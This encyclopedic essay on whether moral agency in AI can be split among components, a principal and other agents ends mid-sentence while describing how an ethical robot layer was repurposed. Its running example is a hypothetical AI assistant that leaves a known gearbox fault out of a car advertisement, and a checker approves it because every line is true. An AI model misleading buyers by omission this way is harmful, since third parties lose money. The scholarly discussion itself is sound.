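# Modular, surrogate and distributed moral agency in artificial systems

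## Agents, moral agents and the kinds of responsibility

Moral agency is the capacity to do things that are right or wrong and that count as one's own doing. Western philosophers have mostly reserved it for human beings. Computers that act without a person steering each step have reopened the questions of whether a machine can be a moral agent and whether moral agency must belong to a single entity. Modular moral agency divides the work among components of one system. Surrogate moral agency divides it between a person and a machine that acts for that person. Distributed moral agency spreads it across many agents and processes, none of which does all of it. Authors disagree over whether a moral agent needs a mind, free will or only certain behaviour, and the answer affects what one can say about each kind of division.

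### A car sale

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to sell her car. The assistant has a planning component, which plans and carries out the sale, and a separate ethics component, which checks every message before the assistant sends it. The planning component finds an unopened garage report in Ana's e-mails showing that the gearbox is failing. The advertisement form has no field for faults, so the planning component leaves the report out. The ethics component receives only the finished advertisement and approves it because every line is true.

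An outside pricing service takes the make, age and mileage and returns 9,000 euros, the going rate for a sound car. The assistant then bargains with a second AI agent, acting for a buyer, which accepts 9,000 because the price matches its own market figures. With that gearbox the car is worth 7,000, so the buyer has overpaid by 2,000 euros, although nobody has made a false statement.

The sale involves all three kinds of division. Inside the assistant, one component had the garage report and a different one checked for honesty. The assistant also stood in for Ana, its principal (the person for whom an agent acts), as a broker would. The loss resulted from several steps that each look harmless, which makes it an example of what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a distributed moral action.

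### Four senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the buyer's loss depends on what "responsible" means. Being causally responsible for an outcome only means having helped to cause it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a glass tube of toxins, killing colleagues. She caused the deaths, whether or not she is to blame for them. The pricing service is responsible for the buyer's loss in the same sense.

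Moral responsibility is more demanding. A morally responsible agent is a fit target of blame or praise for an outcome. Accountability is an obligation to explain the outcome to someone and to accept correction or sanction. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, so a court might make Ana refund the buyer even if she did nothing blameworthy.

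Accountability and liability also differ in how many people they cover. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises, observed that people tend to stop looking for a liable party once they have found one, so nobody else has to answer for the outcome. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone connected with the outcome. Ana's refund would close the legal case, but the people who designed a form with no field for faults would still owe an explanation.

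According to the same encyclopedia entry, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, with some control over events. She must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences. And she must have acted freely.

Computers make all of these conditions harder to meet. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information that their own ships lacked. The system weakened the knowledge condition even for people who had the right answer. Computers can also reduce freedom, though less visibly. Where software issues student loans or speeding fines, the official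 at the counter has little discretion left, and in practice the managers and programmers who turned the law into rules make the decisions.

For Ana the causal condition holds, since she started the sale and could have stopped it. Nobody forced her. The case against her turns on knowledge: she did not know about the gearbox, but a careful seller would have opened the report. The assistant is harder to place. It contributed causally, and it had the report. Whether it knew anything, or was free, depends on what sort of agent it is. (Engineers do call such systems autonomous, but they mean that the system can run for long periods without a human in the loop, which is a much weaker thing than free will.)

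### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor, sets out a classification of machines that much of the field still uses. The lowest category is the ethical impact agent, whose behaviour helps or harms people whether or not anyone meant it to, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Designers can also build in vices, and Moor's example is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

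An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts *from* ethics and not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

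The pricing service in the car sale is an ethical impact agent. An ethics component that blocks any advertisement containing a false statement is an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, the component would have to weigh Ana's interest in a good price against the buyer's interest in knowing about the gearbox. Even with good principles, it could not have done that in this case because it never received the garage report.

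Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents and leave open the possibility of full ones. He answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics by pointing to chess programs, which play well without consciousness because they receive adequate information and process it well. The comparison is a little too easy, because ethics lacks a universally accepted criterion of success like winning in chess. Moor partly allowed for this by proposing to test a machine mainly on the justifications it could give, since people disagree about the verdicts. The obstacle he rated most serious in 2009, the lack of common-sense knowledge, has shrunk a great deal with language models, which can produce fairly fluent text about a hidden gearbox fault and the reasons for disclosing it. This progress has not resolved the metaphysical question of whether a machine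 without consciousness can really do ethics.

### Mindless morality

One response is to set aside metaphysical questions. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their "mind-less morality" depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria.

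- It is interactive: it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- It is autonomous: it can change state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptive: it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. It is morally good if a function *f* of its observable features never exceeds a tolerance *t* that people have agreed on. For an e-mail filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

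Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. Donald Michie's MENACE, a machine from 1961, is an example. It played noughts and crosses with some 300 matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, removed beads after a loss and added beads after a draw or a win, until the machine stopped losing. Someone who watches a single game sees interaction and autonomy but no adaptation. Over a whole tournament the style of play changes, so at that level MENACE is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes sees a fixed rule and a changing number of beads, so at that level MENACE no longer counts as adaptive.

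Ana's assistant could be in the same position. If it keeps notes on her preferences while the model underneath has fixed weights, Ana sees an assistant that learns to bargain differently over the months, while its developer sees the same rule applied to a longer file of notes. The assistant would then be an agent for Ana under Floridi and Sanders's test, but perhaps not for the developer.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contains an objection to that result. From the designer's point of view, an artificial agent that cannot modify its controlling table is visibly different from a human being. On this argument, such an agent is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi's partial defence is that levels of abstraction can be compared, so some suit a given purpose better than others. But if the purpose is to find out who should answer for a harm,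 the designer's view seems better, at least for rigid systems like this.

Floridi and Sanders hold artificial moral agents accountable but not responsible, and they compare them with dogs. A dog can be the source of a good act, such as finding a lost walker, or a bad one, such as wrecking a sofa. People train and correct the animal without holding it morally responsible. They can likewise modify, disconnect or delete a program. They then don't have to blame a human for every harm when the software is too complex for that to be fair.

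Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of an act and open to correction. Accountability in the ordinary sense also includes owing somebody an explanation, so a dog can be accountable only in their narrower sense. In the car sale, retraining the assistant would fully satisfy their notion of accountability, but the buyer would still be 2,000 euros short.

### Johnson's reply

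Deborah Johnson thought that the whole approach looked in the wrong place. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), began from the standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, as when a body moves.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
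4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, meaning someone whom it can help or harm.

She granted that computers plausibly meet conditions 2 to 5. For example, the assistant's internal states cause it to publish an advertisement, and the advertisement costs a buyer money. But in her view computers fail the first condition because they do not have mental states. Even if one described them as having some, she argued, they would lack an intending to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom.

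Johnson still distinguishes computers from morally neutral objects like stones, and calls them moral entities. People create and deploy them on purpose, so they have an intentionality that derives from their designers and users. When somebody acts with a computer, the designer, the artefact and the user are all involved, and all three are proper objects of moral evaluation. For Johnson, any level of abstraction that separates the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it is therefore irrelevant to the debate about moral agency. On this account, Ana rather than the assistant sold the car, using a tool that carried its makers' decisions about what an advertisement contains.

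Neither side thinks the assistant deserves blame, but they disagree about whether one may evaluate the machine by itself. Johnson's position is more useful in practice, because a verdict on the assistant alone leaves open who should make amends and who should redesign the form. Her claim that no computer could ever be a moral agent is weaker, because it depends on a demanding kind of freedom. Floridi and Sanders require only that the system could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and they think some software meets this condition. Johnson requires a stronger freedom, which philosophers have not agreed that human beings possess. Better models would not settle this, since she already expected computers to become far more independent and held that they would still be products of human decisions.

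### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Another approach is to keep the demanding criteria and ask whether a machine could meet them. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, something that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible. This definition is more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's. Semler thinks a moral agent can do without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as how pain feels. But she accepts that it needs access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and memory.

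Her method is to take four capacities that moral agency requires and look for the place where feeling becomes indispensable.

Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but many of these involve no feeling. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it is like to believe this. Moral concepts seem harder to have without feelings because the concept of pain surely involves how pain feels, but people also use a third-person concept when they think about someone else's pain. An entity with only the third-person concept could know that pain is bad, that sufferers want it to stop and how it changes what they do. Being responsive to moral reasons means noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and adjusting one's actions accordingly. Feelings help humans do this but also mislead them.

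Most of the resistance centres on moral understanding. Semler describes it as a set of reasoning abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and applying that explanation to a similar case. She adds that people constantly understand wrongs they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can grasp why being one matters, and people can understand that an octopus's suffering matters although nobody knows what it is like.

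Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's doctoral supervisors, had already argued that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it has not felt every kind of pain. The refugee and octopus examples do not answer this objection, because everyone in them has felt something and can extrapolate from it. Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is to that extent speculative. But she replies that Véliz's side must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having stubbed a toe helps anyone understand betrayal.

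Semler also appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. She asks why we should not hold it responsible if it harmed someone, explained why that was wrong and offered compensation. The example has some force against anyone who accepts that such a being is possible. But it cannot show that engineers could build these abilities without feeling, because it stipulates a being that has them. Semler also allows that it will not persuade philosophers who ground responsibility in emotions. She does establish that an argument against machine moral agency needs more than the claim that machines aren't conscious.

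In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems lack mental states, and so cannot act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. The thesis dates from January 2025, so its assessment of moral competence needs to be revisited for newer models. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler argues that machines that qualified as moral agents without being conscious would still differ from humans in moral status and in feeling, and that this gives grounds for reserving certain decisions for people.

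The thesis also distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also be fit targets of blame. The term "moral agent" usually blurs this distinction. If a later version of Ana's assistant were deontic but not responsible, it would have wronged the buyer by leaving out the gearbox, but blaming it would make no sense. If Ana and the developers also had a good excuse, nobody would be to blame for the wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

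## Whether moral judgement can be divided into parts

In Ana's assistant, one component read the garage report and another checked for honesty. This works only if a component can check for honesty without access to all the information in the rest of the system. Some philosophers doubt that any part of moral judgement can work this way. How far their doubts apply depends on which of at least three meanings of "modular" is intended.

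### Encapsulation, near decomposability and division of labour

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the term "module" its strictest meaning in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of a Fodor module, among them speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is informational encapsulation. While it processes an input, an encapsulated module can use only that input and its own database, not information stored elsewhere in the mind. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. On Fodor's account, this is because the visual system has no access to the new belief.

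Later writers relaxed this condition. Peter Carruthers allows a module to draw on some outside information, but not all of it. Engineers use "module" in a similar sense, for a component with its own task, limited access to information held elsewhere, and a defined interface with the rest of the system.

The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly well insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, although the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Let *r*<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i*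 to cubicle *j* per degree of difference. This rate is large only for pairs in the same room, and is below some small number ε for pairs in different rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the other rooms only through aggregates such as their average temperature.

A division of labour requires only that the parts have different jobs. The planning component and the ethics component could both read every e-mail in Ana's account and still divide the labour.

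People who want a separate ethics component need more than a division of labour. They want to test the component by itself, replace it without rebuilding the planner, and know which part to repair after a failure, which requires something like near decomposability. Some would also like a degree of encapsulation, so that a planner's goal of making a sale cannot influence the checker's verdict. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when viewers know the lines are equal, and a similar resistance to outside information would be useful in a checker. Critics can accept the division of labour and still reject a separate component if they show that encapsulation would deprive it of information it needs, or that the components would have to exchange too much information to count as nearly separate.

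### The argument for division

The case for dividing moral judgement rests on three premises:

1. Moral judgement consists of distinct tasks, such as noticing what matters, applying principles, weighing the results and deciding.
2. A component can do each task with limited information from the others.
3. A fixed rule can combine the results into a verdict.

If all of them hold, a set of components could in principle judge as well as an undivided judge.

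It is fairly plausible that the tasks are distinct, since people can fail at one and succeed at another. A seller may sincerely believe that misleading a buyer is wrong and still not notice that keeping quiet about a faulty gearbox is misleading. The boundaries are blurry, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that even on the traditional picture of the moral person as a person of principle, it takes judgement to see whether a principle applies and what exactly it requires. Applying a principle therefore includes some of the noticing. The other two premises have more serious problems.

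### Reasons that depend on other facts

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument rests on the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason for it, or even a reason against it, in another. That an act is illegal usually counts against doing it. But if the law wrongly interferes in private life, the illegality may count in favour of the act, because breaking the law is a way to protest.

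The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a more ordinary example. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may defeat that reason, so the humour no longer counts at all. An appreciative audience is an enabler, a background condition without which the humour would be no reason to make the remark. A gloomy mood in the room can intensify the reason.

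Adding up scores from separate components can give the wrong answer when one consideration defeats another, so that the second counts for nothing, rather than merely outweighing it. Suppose one component gives a joke +2 for humour and another gives it −1 for offence. The sum is +1, so the system tells the joke. But if the offence defeats the humour, the right total is −1, and the system should not tell it. A designer could repair the rule by making it count humour only when the offence score is zero, and the repaired rule would still be fixed and finite.

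Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, make much the same reply. They argue that reasons may vary with context, but that the variation follows a pattern one could write down. Dancy answers that any principles describing the pattern would be "cosmic accidents". That may trouble a moral theorist, but an engineer could use an accidental pattern if it held reliably. Selim Berker raises a difficulty for particularists who deny that any finitely statable function determines the verdict from the reasons in a case. He argues that without such a function, it becomes unclear what they mean when they say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act. Holism therefore does not refute the premise about a fixed rule, provided that the rule may be complicated, though whether anyone can find the right rule is a separate question.

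It is a stronger objection to the premise about limited information. A component cannot determine how much the humour counts without information about the offence, the audience and the mood. Generalists often deal with such cases by building the conditions into the reason. On their account, a promise is a reason to act if the promised act is not immoral, nobody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy objects that meeting these conditions guarantees only that there is a reason among them. The absence of force, for example, does not itself count in favour of keeping a promise. This objection hardly matters for a machine, since a component that applies the conditions correctly gives the right output. The larger problem is that the list of conditions has no obvious end, and the component needs more information for each one added.

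Cullity (2018) defends a compromise in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, a weak particularism on which some considerations change their force with context and others always count the same way. If dishonesty always counts against an act, a component could safely hold that principle and never revise it. Dancy doubts that even the virtues are so constant, since wiping a torturer's brow is considerate but that is no reason to do it. Even if dishonesty is constant, the component must still determine whether leaving the gearbox out of an advertisement is dishonest, which depends on what the seller knew, what buyers expect and what else the advertisement contains. The constant part of morality would therefore be easy to isolate, but most moral judgement would fall outside it.

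### Fodor's doubt about reasoning in general

Fodor himself thought that only perception and language are modular, and he argued against modules for reasoning from the way people form beliefs. Belief formation is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote, if only we could think of ways to connect them. Belief formation is also what he called Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. An encapsulated system cannot consult the whole body of beliefs, so it cannot form beliefs this way.

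The argument is about belief, but it also applies to moral judgements that depend on facts. A mechanic's e-mail, a recall notice or a remark about where the buyer plans to drive could each change what Ana owes the buyer, and nobody can list every such fact in advance.

The argument does not apply to Carruthers's weaker modules, because they can use some outside information. Defenders of division can also draw on Richard Samuels's point that a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it. A checker with permission to search Ana's e-mails would not have to read thousands of them, but it would need a way to choose what to search for, which is already a large part of noticing what matters.

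Fodor raised a related problem for minds made only of specialised modules. Something has to send each case to the right module, and it cannot be specialised itself because it has to handle every kind of case. In Ana's assistant, the planner would have to recognise the garage report as an ethical matter before passing it on. H. Clark Barrett's answer is a shared workspace where every module posts its results and picks up only what fits it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. If the planner posted the report there, an honesty module could pick it up even if nothing had labelled it as ethical.

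This seems the best reply to Fodor, but it preserves the division of labour by giving up most of the encapsulation. Some failures also remain, because the honesty component can respond only to what the planner posts. But nobody checks every belief before deciding whether to mention a gearbox, so a divided system need only consider what a careful person would.

### Moral sensitivity

Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, concentrates on the task of noticing which features of a situation matter morally, and how they matter. He calls this skill moral sensitivity. Drawing on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, he argues that no complete set of rules can capture it. People learn it through guided practice, somewhat as musicians learn to improvise jazz. It also resembles perception, because a good person often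 sees straight away what a situation requires.

On this view, rules fall short because some morally important features are unique. What a person owes a friend, for example, may depend on a history that no other friendship shares. Graff's claim is weaker than particularism because he leaves room for rules, as long as somebody with moral sensitivity decides when and how to apply them.

He first considers machines that follow programmed rules of the form *F*<sub>1</sub>, …, *F*<sub>n</sub> → *A*, where each *F* is a type of morally relevant feature and *A* is an action. For example, a care robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine might have a rule to alert his family if he refuses and the refusal raises his risk of a lethal disease. Whether it should alert them depends on whether the man can still decide for himself and whether his relatives are overbearing. A programmer could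 add the condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but the robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other things.

The robot could instead receive the description "appropriately concerned". Graff says that whoever supplies the description has then done a crucial part of the moral work. He means human operators, but the same holds if another component supplies it. Noticing can be separated from applying principles, but the component labelled "ethics" may then perform the easier of the two tasks.

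Graff also considers machines that learn from examples, such as neural networks, which can pick out features that nobody specified. Marcello Guarini trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it handled new cases with some accuracy. But Graff argues that any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in many different ways. Humans mostly extend them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. Machines do not share this form of life. A robot that has learned to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread, in which case it will also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when shops begin to sell it.

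Graff admits that such a machine might in principle do as well as a good person, but concludes that nobody could know this in advance. His reply to the objection that humans also make moral mistakes is that we can correct humans by explaining, appealing to their imagination and watching whether they understand. He thought we could only retrain a network on more examples and hope that it worked.

That reply is less convincing now that people correct language models in ordinary sentences and the models can restate the point and apply it to a new case. Graff could reasonably answer that fluent agreement is weak evidence of understanding in a system trained on the writing of people who do share a form of life. But his objection then becomes a question about how reliably particular systems behave in unfamiliar situations, which has to be tested. His argument about learning also applies just as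 much to undivided machines, so a defender of division could accept it and claim only that splitting up the work makes matters no worse.

Graff is more hopeful about limited domains. A rule-based system may be enough where people can list nearly all the relevant features and state without exceptions how each one matters. His example is disaster triage, where many countries already use checklists and decision trees to ration care. But even official decisions often need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in part because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

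Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, found that early robots and programs described as ethical worked only in quite constrained domains. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argues that designers should build moral machines "bottom-up" from the particular human practice in which each will operate. They would pay close attention to how people in that practice behave, including in ways that have nothing to do with morality. For a car-selling assistant, designers would study what sellers and buyers expect of each other before writing any general rule about honesty.

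### Evidence from human psychology

If human moral judgement turned out to be modular, that would answer much of the philosophical doubt, because humans are the best moral judges anyone knows of. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) makes the boldest proposal, which compares moral judgement with the grammar of a language. He argues that people apply rules they cannot state to a mental description of who did what, with what intention and to what effect. One rule prohibits intentional battery, roughly harmful contact without consent. Another is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means to it.

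Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for organs. Both choices kill one person to save five, but Mikhail found that 90 per cent of a diverse group of subjects permitted diverting the trolley and 92 per cent said the transplant was wrong. The two rules explain this, since the surgeon uses the victim's body as a means, while the death on the track is a side effect. In Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, around 90 per cent of respondents would permit diverting the trolley, but only around 10 per cent would permit pushing a man in front of it to stop it.

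People also seem unable to explain these verdicts well. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave a large web sample a series of such dilemmas to test whether judgements that follow the principle of double effect come from conscious reasoning with it. The gap they describe between judging and justifying resembles one of Fodor's nine features, limited central accessibility, which means that little information about a module's workings is available outside it. This differs from encapsulation, which limits the information a module can use. A system's workings could be closed to introspection even if it used everything the person knows. Mikhail's own theory requires a lot of information, because a judge deciding whether the surgeon intends a death or merely foresees it may need any fact about the surgeon's beliefs and plans.

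It is also uncertain whether people have a dedicated moral rule here. Sinhababu, in *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect*, argues that we imagine intended harms more vividly than foreseen ones, so we feel more averse to them and judge them worse. If so, general facts about imagination would produce the same pattern without such a rule. The pattern may also be less firm than the 90 per cent figures suggest, because *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics* reports surveys in which the judgement that one may divert the trolley was neither widespread nor stable. Mikhail claims only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty, which seems about right.

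Joshua Greene explains the trolley verdicts as a competition between quick emotional responses, inherited from primate ancestors, and "sophisticated abstract reasoning that can be applied to any subject matter". He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas, and found that cases like pushing the man engaged regions associated with emotion more than cases like diverting the trolley did. Critics later pointed out that the dilemmas differed in much besides physical contact, and that a few unusual ones accounted for most of the difference in response times. Even if Greene is right, only the emotional process looks at all like a module, since Fodor thought that reasoning which applies to any subject matter could not be one.

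*Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022) describes a later, more careful test of whether personal force, such as pushing someone with one's own muscles, interacts with intention in moral judgement. People from distinct cultural groups rated acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). After excluding people already familiar with the dilemmas, the researchers had 3,984 participants for the trolley cases and 3,513 for similar cases involving speedboats. Where force and intention do interact, judgement is holistic in a small, measurable way, because the weight of a push depends on the purpose behind it. A component that scored pushes alone could not then produce a score for another component to add.

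Studies of brain damage give the clearest evidence that moral judgement depends on separate functions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, helps to bring emotion into decisions. Patients with damage there are more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man to his death to save several others, but they judge less emotional dilemmas much as others do. An injury can therefore change one contribution to moral judgement and leave others largely intact, as we would expect if different parts of the brain made different contributions. This does not show that the damaged region worked without access to the person's other knowledge. Nor does it show that the region served morality alone, since such patients also tend to make poor choices in gambling tasks that involve no moral question.

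Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph propose modules for several kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They use "module" in the looser sense of later writers, to mean a learned or innate tendency to react quickly to certain patterns. Their theory might explain why people notice some wrongs immediately. But people can react to a concealed gearbox fault only if they know about it, so a module that detects unfairness still depends on the rest of the mind for its facts. The human evidence supports functional division well, but there is hardly any evidence for encapsulation.

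### What the split costs in the car sale

The ethics component in Ana's assistant is encapsulated in nearly Fodor's sense, since its only input is the text of the advertisement. Suppose another seller has the same model, with the same age and mileage but a sound gearbox, and uses the same wording as Ana. The checker must treat the two advertisements alike. If it approves both, Ana's buyer overpays, and if it blocks both, an honest seller cannot advertise. A more capable checker would have the same problem, because the text doesn't show which gearbox is sound.

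The designers could add a field for known faults. The planner would then have to recognise that the garage report belongs there, so the honesty of the advertisement would depend on a component that nobody built to be honest. Alternatively, the designers could let the checker search Ana's e-mails. It would find the report, but it would also repeat much of the planner's reading, see more of Ana's private life and be exposed to whatever the planner has written in favour of a quick sale.

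A simpler remedy is to have the checker ask the planner a few set questions before it approves anything. This works fairly well for used cars, because everyone knows to ask about faults, and a question about repairs would probably have revealed the gearbox problem. But it would not have revealed a letter in the same inbox announcing that the city will ban diesel cars of that age next spring.

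## Separate ethics components in robots and AI systems

The checker in Ana's assistant follows a design that roboticists have used since the 2000s. A controller proposes one or more actions, and before the machine acts, a separate component blocks the unacceptable ones or ranks the whole set. Some components check each action against a list of rules, while others predict its consequences and score them.

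### Arkin's ethical governor

The computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first such system to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. They took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in five steps:

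1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether any rule obliges the machine to attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable collateral damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
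5. It either lets the attack go ahead or reports the rule that stopped it to the planning software and the human operator.

Arkin's team ran the governor in simulation. When a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. When the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi, the governor chose a release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this because the designers had given it a table of hypothetical values for how much collateral damage each level of military importance justifies.

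The governor can apply its rules only to the evidence it receives. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged assuming that a robot could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and their scenarios supplied that information in advance. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the other systems they surveyed gathered evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made. Graff would expect this, since he thinks noticing what matters is a large part of moral judgement.

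Most of the surveyed components also only veto or rank the options other software generates. A veto could only have kept Ana's advertisement offline, not added a line about the gearbox.

### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, designed a component that can also propose actions of its own. Their Ethical Layer has four modules:

- The generation module adds alternatives to the actions that the robot's ordinary controller proposes.
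- The prediction module works out what each action would lead to, usually by simulating the robot, the people nearby and their surroundings.
- The evaluation module scores each predicted outcome against a set of ethical rules. It can then forbid an action, enforce one, or ask the generation module for more.
- The interpretation module turns the result into an explanation for people. The researchers did not build this module for their experiments, and kept detailed logs instead.

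Vanderelst and Winfield accept that the brain probably makes moral decisions with the same machinery as other decisions. They argue for a separate layer purely on engineering grounds. Such a layer is easier to test and change, can go into many kinds of robot, can act as a last check before the robot moves, and can keep records for engineers to read after a failure.

### The NAO experiments

The researchers tested the layer with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A blue robot carried the Ethical Layer and a red one played the human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the researchers designated one location as dangerous in each test. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. The blue robot could walk at about 8 centimetres per second and the red one at only 3, so the blue robot had time to get in the red one's way. Both stopped if they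 came within half a metre of each other.

The layer used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as its rules, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them unless this would endanger a human, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty. The researchers chose the laws as a convenient test and did not recommend them for practical use.

About once a second, the layer inferred the human's destination from the direction of its gaze. It then considered up to five destinations for the robot: A, B and three points along the human's path. For each of them it simulated where both robots would end up and gave each robot a safety score,

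*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>),

where *d* is the final distance in metres from the dangerous location. The score is about 0.08 at that location and 0.92 half a metre away. If nobody had given an order and the human's score was above 0.75, the layer added the two scores together. Otherwise it counted only the human's. It overrode the robot's current goal only if the totals for the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

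| Test | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot starts towards B, which is dangerous, and the human stands still | Went to A instead |
| Obedience | The human stands still and orders the robot to B, which is dangerous | Went to B |
| Human safety | The human walks towards A, which is dangerous, while the robot heads for B | Blocked the human, then continued to B |
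| Safety against obedience | As above, but the human has ordered the robot to B | Blocked the human, then obeyed |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four tests. In the obedience test, the order itself did not affect the scores. After an order, only the human's safety counted, and a human standing still was equally safe whatever the robot did. Every option had the same score, so the layer did not intervene and the robot followed the order. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, gave obedience its own term, +1 for carrying out an order and −1 for disregarding it, and reported the same behaviour in the four tests.

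These demonstrations took place in a very simple world, and the layer failed when Vanderelst and Winfield added a second human and sent the two towards different dangerous locations. They thought a reasonable robot would first save the person closest to danger and then try to save the other. Instead, the layer added up both humans' safety scores and selected the best single action, so the robot saved the slower human, who was further from danger. The researchers had not foreseen this, although they had written all the rules themselves.

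### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a version of the same layer to show how easily someone could repurpose it. Their robots played a game with two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. The red robot again played the human, and only the blue robot had information about which button was correct. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and its program assumed that the human would follow its pointing.

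The layer calculated a score for each robot that rose with its final distance from the wrong button. The researchers then changed a single line of code, which determined what the layer maximised:

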